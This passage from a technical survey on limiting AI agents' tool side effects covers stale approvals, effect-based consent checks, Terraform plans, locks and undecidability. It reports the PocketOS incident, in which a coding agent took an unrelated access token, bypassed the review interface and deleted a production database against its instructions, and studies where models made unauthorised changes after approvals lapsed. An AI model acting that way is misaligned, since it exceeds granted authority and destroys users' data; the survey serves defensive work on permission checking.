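| The same model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A checker that sees only the request and the command can't tell a dangerous task from its twin, so to be sound it would have to block all 102 twins. That is the greatest possible loss of useful work, and it results from not having the tool's code. Reading the code doesn't automatically prevent the loss. The model that predicted effects could read the files named in the command, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins because its predictions remained uncertain. A sound analyser might have distinguished more of the twins from the dangerous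 tasks, but Wu and colleagues didn't include one.

The test puts CARE at a disadvantage, because CARE was never meant to look inside the tools that a command starts. It favors Caper, because a container can roll back every deletion and overwrite inside it. Caper can't recall a message that has left the container, so it keeps the network off. Half the tasks are dangerous, so the test is a poor guide to what share of alerts would be real in ordinary work.

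A fair comparison also has to specify what the user permits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded the actions of three coding agents and resubmitted them to the agents' permission checkers without running them. Given only the users' original requests, the checkers approved 67% to 92% of unauthorised actions and blocked 10% to 42% of authorised ones. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files. With these limits stated, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the same unauthorised actions and blocked 2% to 3% of the authorised ones.

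Making a checker stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Here both kinds fell, so some of the refusals that seem to result from a loose bound probably result from missing information about what the user wants.

The same method could compare a sound analysis, a scorer like CARE and a sandbox. It would need the code of every tool, recorded sessions in which harmful calls are as rare as in real use, and a label marking each effect as reversible or irreversible. Resubmitting recorded calls would measure the errors but not the lost work, because an agent does something else after a call is refused. To measure lost work, researchers would also have to run the tasks live and count how many the agents finish.

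## Does the approved effect still hold at execution?

A sound bound covers every state that may hold when the call executes, but a person who approves a call has usually seen its effects in only one state. If the state changes before the call runs, the approval may no longer match what the call does. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. The interval is often a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but with an agent it can last for hours because the person may be away when the prompt appears.

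### Twelve inactive accounts become forty

Suppose an agent asks to delete inactive accounts with this database command:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2025-12-01'
```

The client searches with the same condition, finds 12 accounts and shows them to the user, who approves the deletion. Before the command runs, a colleague imports 28 old accounts from another system. The command then deletes 40 accounts.

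Let s₀ be the state at approval and s₁ the state at execution. The tool t and the arguments a are the same both times, but the effects W(t, a, s₀) include 12 deletions and W(t, a, s₁) include 40. A client that only compares the approved request with the executed one would miss this change.

Comparing the number of accounts would catch this case but not every case. If three of the 12 owners had logged in and the import had added three old accounts, the command would still delete 12, including three that nobody had approved.

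The same thing can happen wherever a request refers to something indirectly:

| Request | Meaning at approval | Meaning at execution | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email a report to `finance@shop.example` | Four employees | Four employees and an outside accountant | Someone added a name to the address alias |
| Refund order 311, with no amount given | $20, the order's total | $180 | The customer added items, and the default amount is the total |
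| Publish the build labelled `latest` | Build 41 | Build 42, which nobody has reviewed | The label now points to another build |

`write_file` has this problem too, if another program replaces `tests/test_a.py` with a symbolic link after the user approves the path.

Such failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, that let Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code do something the user's approval didn't cover. In five of them, something had changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it in the meantime. In the other 12, the approval had never matched the action, as when a prompt left out some of the command's arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection doesn't show how often users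 run into these failures.

An agent's own actions can also make an approval out of date. Santos-Grueiro tested five models in LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and all five put two changes to the same support ticket into one message. The approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, and LangChain then applied the second even though it had been approved for version 7.

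### EffectGuard: approving the effect instead of the call

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, which appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this failure *stale consent*. It proposes EffectGuard, a wrapper around an agent's tools that works with any model:

1. EffectGuard makes a dry run of a risky call to resolve its effects, such as the 12 accounts that a query matches.
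2. The user approves those effects, which become the approved set A.
3. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard works out the effects again and goes ahead only if W(t, a, s₁) ⊆ A.

In the example, EffectGuard would stop the deletion of 40 accounts. If one owner had logged in and the query now matched only 11 of the original 12 accounts, EffectGuard would let the command run without requiring new approval.

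The experiment used calls that language models proposed in four controlled domains, each with four interface designs. Some designs accept a *dynamic handle*, such as a query or an alias, which the tool resolves when it runs. Others require concrete values. Dynamic handles gave substantially more opportunities for stale consent. The models produced 1,377 valid proposals:

| What the approval covers | Unsafe effects beyond those approved | Effect on legitimate calls |
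| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool, the session or the call's arguments | 7.8% of proposals | – |
| Resolved arguments | Some, where a pointer moved or a default changed | The method applied to only 49.0% of cases |
| A locked snapshot of the state | None | Blocked some harmless calls |
| Resolved effects (EffectGuard) | None | Blocked no harmless calls |

The 7.8% equals about 107 proposals. Approving each call's exact arguments was no safer than approving the whole tool, because a query can start to match more accounts while its arguments stay the same.

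Approving resolved arguments would replace the query with a list of 12 account numbers. The import then does no damage, but if an owner logs in after the approval, the command deletes an active account. A developer can avoid both errors by keeping the list and the original condition:

```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (the 12 approved numbers) AND last_login < '2025-12-01'
```

This command can delete only accounts that the user approved and that are still inactive. Few tools let the caller express both conditions so easily.

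A controlled simulation doesn't test the hardest parts of the problem. The 7.8% depends on how often the state changed in the experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often approvals go stale in real work. EffectGuard's perfect score requires a dry run that finds every relevant effect, which is far easier in a domain the experimenters built. If the dry run omitted an effect, such as the metrics message from `write_file`, that effect would be missing from both the approved set and the recheck, and EffectGuard would let the call run. A simulation also can't show whether people would read a list of resolved effects more carefully than they read today's prompts.

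An approval should also expire once the agent has used it, or the agent could issue the same refund twice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ties each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource, the current version of the state and the details on the user's screen, and accepts it only once.

### Comparing what happened with what the user approved

Caper, from Wu and colleagues, avoids predicting the effects a second time by keeping the run that its model judged. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for databases with its EffectMatch system.

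In the EffectMatch example, a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, which adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction, reads a log of what changed and finds the extra record. It then cancels the whole transaction, which undoes both changes. It would also reject the approval if someone had blocklisted the vendor after it was granted, even though the invoice itself hadn't changed.

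EffectMatch requires the changes to equal the approved ones, whereas EffectGuard requires only that they fall within the approved set. EffectMatch would therefore stop a deletion that removed 11 accounts instead of the approved 12. This strictness is useful when a missing change matters, such as when a payment is sent but not recorded. Whether changes count as equal depends on how much detail the comparison includes. At the coarsest setting, EffectMatch compares only the kind of operation, the table and the number of writes, so that comparison alone would accept the deletion of 12 accounts other than the approved ones.

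On 206 public database and business tasks, EffectMatch let every clean run through and stopped every incorrect change in the tests. These results apply to databases whose changes it can observe and hold back. Once a payment request has gone to a bank, EffectMatch can only record a mismatch and stop the agent.

### Clean failures and silent ones

It is much better for a request that no longer fits the current state to fail than to do something else. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) uses *clean failure* for cases where the system refuses the action or the action has no effect. These failures are clean because the agent finds out and can try again. In a *silent failure*, the action changes the wrong thing and is reported as a success.

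Edits to source code show the difference. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line at the top before the edit runs. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines. If the agent had quoted the text it wanted to replace, the editing tool could have found that text in its new place or rejected the edit.

Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He fixed the correct result of each edit beforehand, then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying it:

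| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures after the file changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| A diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| The closest match to quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Identifying a function by its name failed silently in 12.7% of edits even when nothing had changed, because some files contain several functions with the same name. Closest-match editing looks like a good compromise for single-part edits, but silent failures rose to 39.3% when edits had several parts, because each part quoted less text.

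Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for closest-match editing. The agent can usually recover from a refusal by reading the file again, so this seems a good tradeoff for unattended work.

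The second experiment checked 9,930 shell commands before execution. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and the rest had deliberate errors: a missing program, broken syntax or an option that the program doesn't support. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm involved an option that the checker couldn't find in the program's help text. Checking only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

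Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. But none of the deliberate errors used that kind of option, so ignoring it may miss errors in practice.

The shell experiment is less relevant to stale approvals than the editing one. It tests whether a command can run on the machine, and most commands with an unsupported option would have produced an error anyway. `rm -rf /*` would pass all three checks. Althoubi accepts this limit and assumes the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to get around the check. An agent manipulated by an attacker could send valid commands that do the wrong thing.

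The errors were also artificial. The only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits from a Claude model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents fail silently in ordinary work.

### When a saved Terraform plan is out of date

Terraform checks whether a saved plan is stale before applying it. Each version of its state file has a *lineage*, which identifies the series of versions it belongs to, and a *serial*, a number that rises with each new version. A saved plan records both, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless both exactly match the latest state file, according to an answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

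This check might have helped at DataTalks.Club, where the agent replaced the current state file with an older one. If the agent had saved a deletion plan before the swap, Terraform would probably have refused to apply it afterwards, because the two state files came from different series.

The check can be too strict. If a colleague changes an unrelated server listed in the same state file, the file's serial number increases and the plan becomes stale, even though its effects would be the same.

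It can also be too lenient, because it compares Terraform's own records without checking the cloud service. *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) demonstrates this with a test on a `t2.micro` server. The test saved a plan to change the server to `t2.medium`, then used AWS's command-line tool to change it to `t2.small`. Terraform doesn't refresh its records when it applies a saved plan, so it set the server to `t2.medium` without detecting the change.

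That result was harmless, but a similar one in the shop example might not be. The owner approves a plan that moves the web server from `t3.micro` to the larger `t3.small`. Traffic then rises, and a colleague uses AWS's website to move the server to `t3.large`. When the agent applies the saved plan, Terraform shrinks the server to `t3.small` while traffic is still high, even though the plan shows an increase.

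Refreshing wouldn't reveal every relevant change either. Suppose the shop's database is empty when the owner approves replacing it, and customers place orders before the agent applies the plan. Terraform records the database's settings but not its contents, so a new plan wouldn't show the orders.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform also applies a saved plan without asking for further approval, even for deletions, because it treats passing the plan file as the approval. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to ensure that it can apply only plans a person has accepted. Applying without a saved plan shortens the time between planning and execution, but cloud resources can still change while the user reads the new plan.

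### Locks, rechecks and conditional writes

EffectGuard's last step is a recheck, and a recheck alone leaves a short gap. In the example, this could happen:

```
10:00:00.00   the client rechecks the query: 12 accounts
10:00:00.02   another program adds 28 old accounts
10:00:00.05   the deletion runs: 40 accounts
```

Checking again at 10:00:00.04 would narrow the gap but wouldn't close it, because some time always passes between one request and the next. To close it, the system has to keep others from changing the data in between, or make the check and the change a single step.

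| Method | What the tool has to provide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recheck | A way to read the state or make a dry run | The state can change after the check |
| Lock | A lock that everyone who can change the data must respect | Other work has to wait |
| Conditional write | A condition that the server tests in the same indivisible step as the change | The condition may leave out something that matters |

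A client that locked the accounts until the user answered the prompt might block everyone else for hours. It makes more sense to take the lock after approval, recheck, make the change and release the lock. Terraform does this with its state file. According to a comment in HashiCorp's code, the caller must hold the lock while the program compares serials and writes the new state. But the lock applies only to people who use Terraform, so it wouldn't have stopped the colleague on AWS's website.

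With a conditional write, the client sends the version it expects along with the change, and the server rejects the change if the current version is different. HashiCorp's hosted service similarly protects state files by rejecting an upload with error 412, "Precondition Failed", unless the new file's serial is higher than the current one (*HTTP 412 Status Encountered When Uploading a New State File Version*).

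A condition protects only the facts it includes. Santos-Grueiro tested a system in which one service stored approvals and another stored support tickets. Each result below was the same in all 15 runs:

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the final check | Approval withdrawn after the final check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Conditional write on the ticket's version | Change goes through | Change goes through |
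| Recheck of both services | Blocked | Change goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Blocked | Blocked |

The conditional write didn't catch the withdrawn approval because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket. With a *reservation*, the approval service issues a permit for one exact change to one version of the ticket, and the ticket service uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change. If the user withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires, so it should last only a short time.

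The extra checks are fast. Santos-Grueiro's authorization software added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. Refusals are a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, only one succeeded, because its change gave the ticket a new version and made the other 15 requests stale. Each of those would need a new approval from a person.

More specific conditions reduce these refusals. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues that an old snapshot is acceptable if everything the decision depended on is still current. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, conditions limited to the relevant facts let through all nine harmless changes that a service-wide counter had blocked.

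Someone has to choose which facts an approval depends on. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a system that ties each approval to the exact action and to selected facts about the user's authority and the policy. The system blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid after approval and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. Checking only at approval time let every invalid action through. But on a broader set of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, Shu's system let 25% of the invalid effects through, because the set included conditions the system doesn't track.

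Telling the agent that an approval, or a fact behind it, has changed also helps. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the models' instructions allowed a change only while its approval was valid. Without a notice that the approval or its basis had changed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs. With a notice it made none, and GPT-5.6 Sol's total fell from 25 to one. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still made 15, mostly because it had requested the change before the notice could arrive. Even a careful model can't respond to something that happens after its last turn, and in LangChain an approved call runs without the model seeing the state again.

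*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the tool that checks and the tool that acts into one, which removes that turn. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures reduced the share of runs with such a gap from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. The combined tool still needs a lock or a conditional write inside it if other programs can change the same data.

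A caller can't add either of these to a remote service that doesn't offer them, but it can recheck just before sending the request and make the request as specific as possible. For instance, a mail server may expand an address alias only after it has accepted the message, so a client that wants to limit who receives the report has to send it to the four employees' own addresses.

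## What can be known about an arbitrary tool?

No method can always determine whether a tool will delete a file, even with the tool's complete code. This limit is mathematical, so a better analyser or model can't overcome it. A caller without the code has a different and usually more pressing problem.

### Why no program can predict every deletion

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves a theorem about programs that produce sets of numbers. If some of these sets have a property and others don't, no general method can tell from a program whether its set has the property. The theorem concerns what a program produces, not how it is written, so it is still easy to check whether the code contains the word `delete`.

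Similar reasoning applies to file deletion, even though it isn't a property of a set of numbers. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) analyzes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each one may run.

Suppose someone has a checker, `deletes(t)`, that always finishes and always reports correctly whether tool t will delete `report.txt`. Take any program P and any input w, and build this tool:

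```
tool():
    simulate P on input w, keeping P away from the real disk
    delete report.txt
```

If P eventually stops, the tool reaches its last line and deletes the file. If P runs forever, the tool never gets there. So

deletes(tool) = yes exactly when P halts on w.

The checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. If `halts(p, x)` always gave the right answer, a programmer could write:

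```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) then loop forever
    else stop
```

When `contrary` receives its own text as input, it stops exactly when `halts` reports that it won't. So `halts` can't always be right, and `deletes` can't exist either.

Rice showed that his result also holds for programs that return an answer for every input. It is therefore relevant to real tools, which normally finish, if only because the client sets a time limit. For example, a tool could take a number n, simulate P for n steps, and delete the file only if P has stopped by then. Every call finishes, but some value of n leads to a deletion if and only if P halts, so no general method can decide whether the tool ever deletes anything.

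A single call with a known n and a time limit is easier to check, because a checker can simulate it. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must, for some programs, run for about as long as the limit. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any early answer is wrong. In the worst case, a check that never errs is therefore no faster than running the tool in a sandbox for the whole period.

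### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is exact for every program, but a checker can still compute sound bounds, for example by abstract interpretation. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

Every sound checker rejects some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any given checker. The program, which is only slightly longer than the checker, searches for a proof of its own harmlessness that the checker would accept, and deletes the file if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept any such proof, because the program would then find it and delete the file. So the search never succeeds, and the program is harmless but uncertified.

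Restricting the language can make exact answers possible. If a tool can only carry out a fixed list of copies and deletions, a checker can read the list. A checker can also handle loops if the program has a small, known number of states, because the program must eventually stop or repeat a state. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 three-state programs of one simple kind and found that 894 would perform the forbidden operation.

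He also tried a cruder rule, which refuses any program that contains the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. It accepted 71.9% of the harmless three-state programs and 47.3% of the harmless five-state ones. Exact answers were available for all of these programs, so no mathematical limit forced the rule to refuse the other harmless ones. Many false alarms from real analysers may also be avoidable with more work.

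Linux uses a restriction of this kind. Its kernel accepts small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if a verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite. With another method, *proof-carrying code*, the developer supplies a proof with the program, and the user's machine only has to check it.

Confinement avoids the theorem because a runtime monitor only has to recognise a file deletion when the tool attempts one, without having to predict whether it ever will. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares runtime monitoring with static analysis and program rewriting.

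Some rules about disclosure are harder to check than rules about deletion. Anyone who watches a tool for long enough will see any deletion it makes. But to check that a tool's published output doesn't depend on a secret, an observer has to compare runs with different secrets. If one run stops producing output before the other, the observer can't tell whether it has finished or is just slow. Pérez-Acle proves that under these conditions no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. A cautious client can instead use a stricter rule, such as "send nothing", because a monitor can recognise any message.

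To test how often undecidability matters in practice, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. Running each program for only 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of these, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Real tools don't resemble random programs, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the results support his conclusion that undecidability is rarely an obstacle unless somebody writes a program to defeat the checker. A developer who wants to hide a deletion can do so much more easily by keeping the code private.

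### When the caller has no code

A remote service may run a program so simple that an analyser could bound its side effects in a second, but a caller who sees only requests and replies can't run the analyser on it.

Suppose a client has sent a document service 1,000 requests and every reply looked right. The record fits a service that only stores the documents. It also fits these:

- a service that sends a copy of every document to another company;
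- a service that behaves well until the first day of next month;
- a service that deletes the account when it receives a file name longer than 200 characters.

More trials might expose the last two, but only if the client tries the right date or file name. No number of trials would expose the copying if the replies stayed the same. These requests can't rule out other effects in untested cases. Caruca's trial runs of local commands have the same limit, but Caruca can at least inspect the disk after each run.

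A client may still decide to rely on a service with a good record and a reputation to lose. That decision may be reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about the operator and does not limit what the tool can do. Li and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption for ConLeash, which limits calls by their arguments, when they exclude malicious servers from the threats it addresses.

Documentation written in good faith can also leave a tool's effects unclear. Railway, which hosts software and databases, has two pages about restoring a database from a backup. According to *Backups*, backups newer than the restored one remain on the old disk, but the other page warns that restoring removes them. Read literally, the two pages can't both describe the current service, and a caller can't check the code to find out which is right.

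### The PocketOS deletion

Railway was also the host in a widely reported accident. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent used a single call to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the company's side. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk that holds a database. It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent Railway this request:

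```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held live data. The episode took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared along with the database. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the following Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

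Railway's version agrees about the request but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

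The request omits most of what a reviewer would need to know. It contains an action and an identifier, but nothing to show that the volume belonged to the live system. It also contains nothing about backups, although Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes them all. Nor does it show whether the deletion could be undone, which depended on how the request arrived. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface was immediate. A Railway employee explains this difference in the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026) to another customer, whose volume had been deleted 11 days before PocketOS's.

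Each of the four approaches would have revealed something different.

**Effect types.** A compiler could have reported that the agent's code used the network, and a typed wrapper for Railway could have marked `volumeDelete` as destructive, but neither would have identified the volume as live. Capabilities could in principle have limited the agent to staging, but only if they also blocked access to either the file containing the token or the connection to Railway. The token was ordinary text, so any code that could read the file and contact Railway could use the token's full authority.

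**A plan** would probably have revealed the most. To compute one, Railway would have had to look up the identifier, so the plan could have named the volume and its environment. Railway's website already collects changes and shows them for review before they take effect, but the agent bypassed it by calling the API directly. A plan would have mentioned the backups only if Railway's developers had included them. At DataTalks.Club, too, automated backups were deleted along with the database, although the plan didn't list them separately.

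**Code analysis.** The agent sent the request with `curl`, a common program for contacting web addresses. An analyser with rules only for `curl` could have established that the command might do anything the token permitted, which was nearly everything in the account. With a specification of Railway's interface, it could have narrowed this to the permanent deletion of one volume, which would have been enough to apply a rule that forbids deletions. But the command's text alone couldn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

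A sandbox that hid files unrelated to the task would have kept the token out of reach. One that blocked Railway's address would have stopped the request and shown where it was going, though the staging work may have needed that address. Running the command under `try` with its default settings wouldn't have stopped the request.

A narrower token would have been the simplest protection. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, and if it had allowed only that, Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent believed. The agent's instructions already prohibited running destructive commands unless asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

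Railway has since changed the interface to delay all deletions by 48 hours, so the same request now has a milder effect. A separate post by Abdelwahab includes a simplified version of the code that delays a deletion. This code runs on Railway's machines and isn't part of anything the caller sends. A client that had recorded `volumeDelete` as immediate and permanent would now be too cautious, which does little harm. If Railway had made the opposite change, the client's bound would have become false without any change in the request.

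### What remote attestation would add

*Remote attestation* lets a client check which code a distant machine is running. It requires a processor with a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In outline:

1. The operator publishes the tool's code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does.
2. The client sends the machine a random number.
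3. The processor computes the hash of the program in the protected area. It signs a report that contains the hash, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to that program. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the published code. If they match, it encrypts its request with the key from the report.

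The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The encryption key stops the operator from presenting a report from one machine and then reading the request on another.

Suppose `write_file`, the tool with the undisclosed metrics message, ran on a remote machine with attestation. The client could analyse the published code, find the message, and know that the running program contains it. Attestation would also reveal updates. If an operator changed how deletion works, the hash would change, and the client could refuse further calls until somebody had examined the new version.

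A hash only identifies a program, so someone still has to work out what the program does, with the false alarms that involves. The hash also covers only what the processor measured. If the processor measured a Python interpreter and the interpreter later loads a script from an ordinary disk, the client learns which interpreter is running but nothing about the tool.

The guarantee doesn't cover other services either. An attested program could pass a deletion to an unattested storage system, or send metrics to a company that can use them however it wants. The client must also trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protected area. The operator has to take part too, which a company with proprietary code may refuse to do. It could let an independent auditor examine the code and publish only the approved hash, but clients would then have to trust the auditor.

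### Four limits of black-box calls

Even a client with a sound bound on every call may be unable to keep a whole task consistent. Trofimov and Novikov identify four situations in which client-side software that can only call the tools and read their replies cannot give a general guarantee. They argue from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work, though two of the four closely follow known results about distributed systems.

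The most common is probably an unknown outcome. An agent asks a tool to pay an invoice, and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through, and every way of moving on is risky:

- If the agent sends the request again, it may pay twice.
- If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid.
- If it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened.
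- If it abandons the order without a refund, it may have paid for nothing.

The agent can also wait, but then the task stays unfinished. The bound "this call makes at most one payment" is sound but doesn't help, because the agent needs to know whether the payment happened. The tool has to provide that information, for example by recognising a repeated request and returning the original result, or by letting the client look up the payment's status. In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol gained an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the client a reference number for checking on a long-running call. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reply containing the reference number can get lost too.

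When several agents work at once, their irreversible effects can conflict. Suppose two coding agents start from the same version of a software package and publish incompatible updates. If the registry allows withdrawals, someone can remove one update and redo it on top of the other. If it doesn't, both stay published, and the version users get may depend on which arrived last. The only general remedy is to prevent the conflict, either by sending all updates through one coordinator or by holding back the second until the first is final.

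Outsiders can react to an effect before the agent reverses it. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier orders materials, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The supplier still has the materials, even though the withdrawal worked. No declaration by the email tool could have listed that order among the tool's effects. The agent can avoid the problem by keeping the offer private until it is final, but that isn't always possible. In a negotiation, for example, the agent can't find out how the other side will respond without making an offer.

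The remaining limit arises when several irreversible effects must either all happen or not happen at all. For example, an agent may want both a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel room from two different companies, or neither, but the hotel's service fails after the agent has bought the flight. Holding both purchases in a queue until the end, as Atomix would, only shortens the risky period, because one purchase still has to go out before the other. To remove the risk, both companies would have to let the agent reserve first and confirm later, and keep the reservation valid even if the agent crashes in between.

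Better information about tools can prevent some related mistakes. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. If both tools could have returned a price without making a booking, the agent could have seen that the €1,600 total exceeded its budget before spending anything.

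### The best available bound for each kind of tool

A tool may itself be an agent. A call such as "fix the billing error" can start another model, which then chooses its own tools. Nobody can list the exact effects in advance, because the model selects its actions as it runs and may act differently on the same request next time. Any bound on the call's effects has to cover everything the model's tools can do, including what they can do with any credentials the model finds. At PocketOS, those credentials included a token for managing web domains.

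For each kind of tool, the table gives the tightest bound on side effects that a careful user could realistically obtain, and what other people or systems would have to provide.

| Kind of tool | Best available bound | Cooperation it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure function | No outside effects, for any input | A developer who uses a language whose compiler checks effects, or a sandbox with no access to files or the network |
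| Local file tool | Changes only to the files that the call's arguments identify, with no messages sent | A sandbox for each call, and a tool that can work within it |
| Shell command | The file changes recorded in a run on a temporary copy, with the network off | None from the command's developer, but someone has to review the changes before applying them |
| Declared infrastructure | The resources and settings in a saved plan, excluding scripts and stored data | A provider that plans accurately and keeps to the plan, and credentials that don't let the agent bypass it |
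| Database | The exact records changed, including changes by triggers, before they become permanent | A database that supports transactions and reports every change, with no triggers that contact outside systems |
| Remote service | Disclosure of whatever the client sends, plus any action that the credentials permit, if the operator enforces their limits | An honest operator that offers narrow credentials; a tighter bound also needs a reliable preview or attested code |
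| Tool run by another model | Everything that the model's tools and reachable credentials allow | Whoever runs the model has to confine it and limit its credentials |
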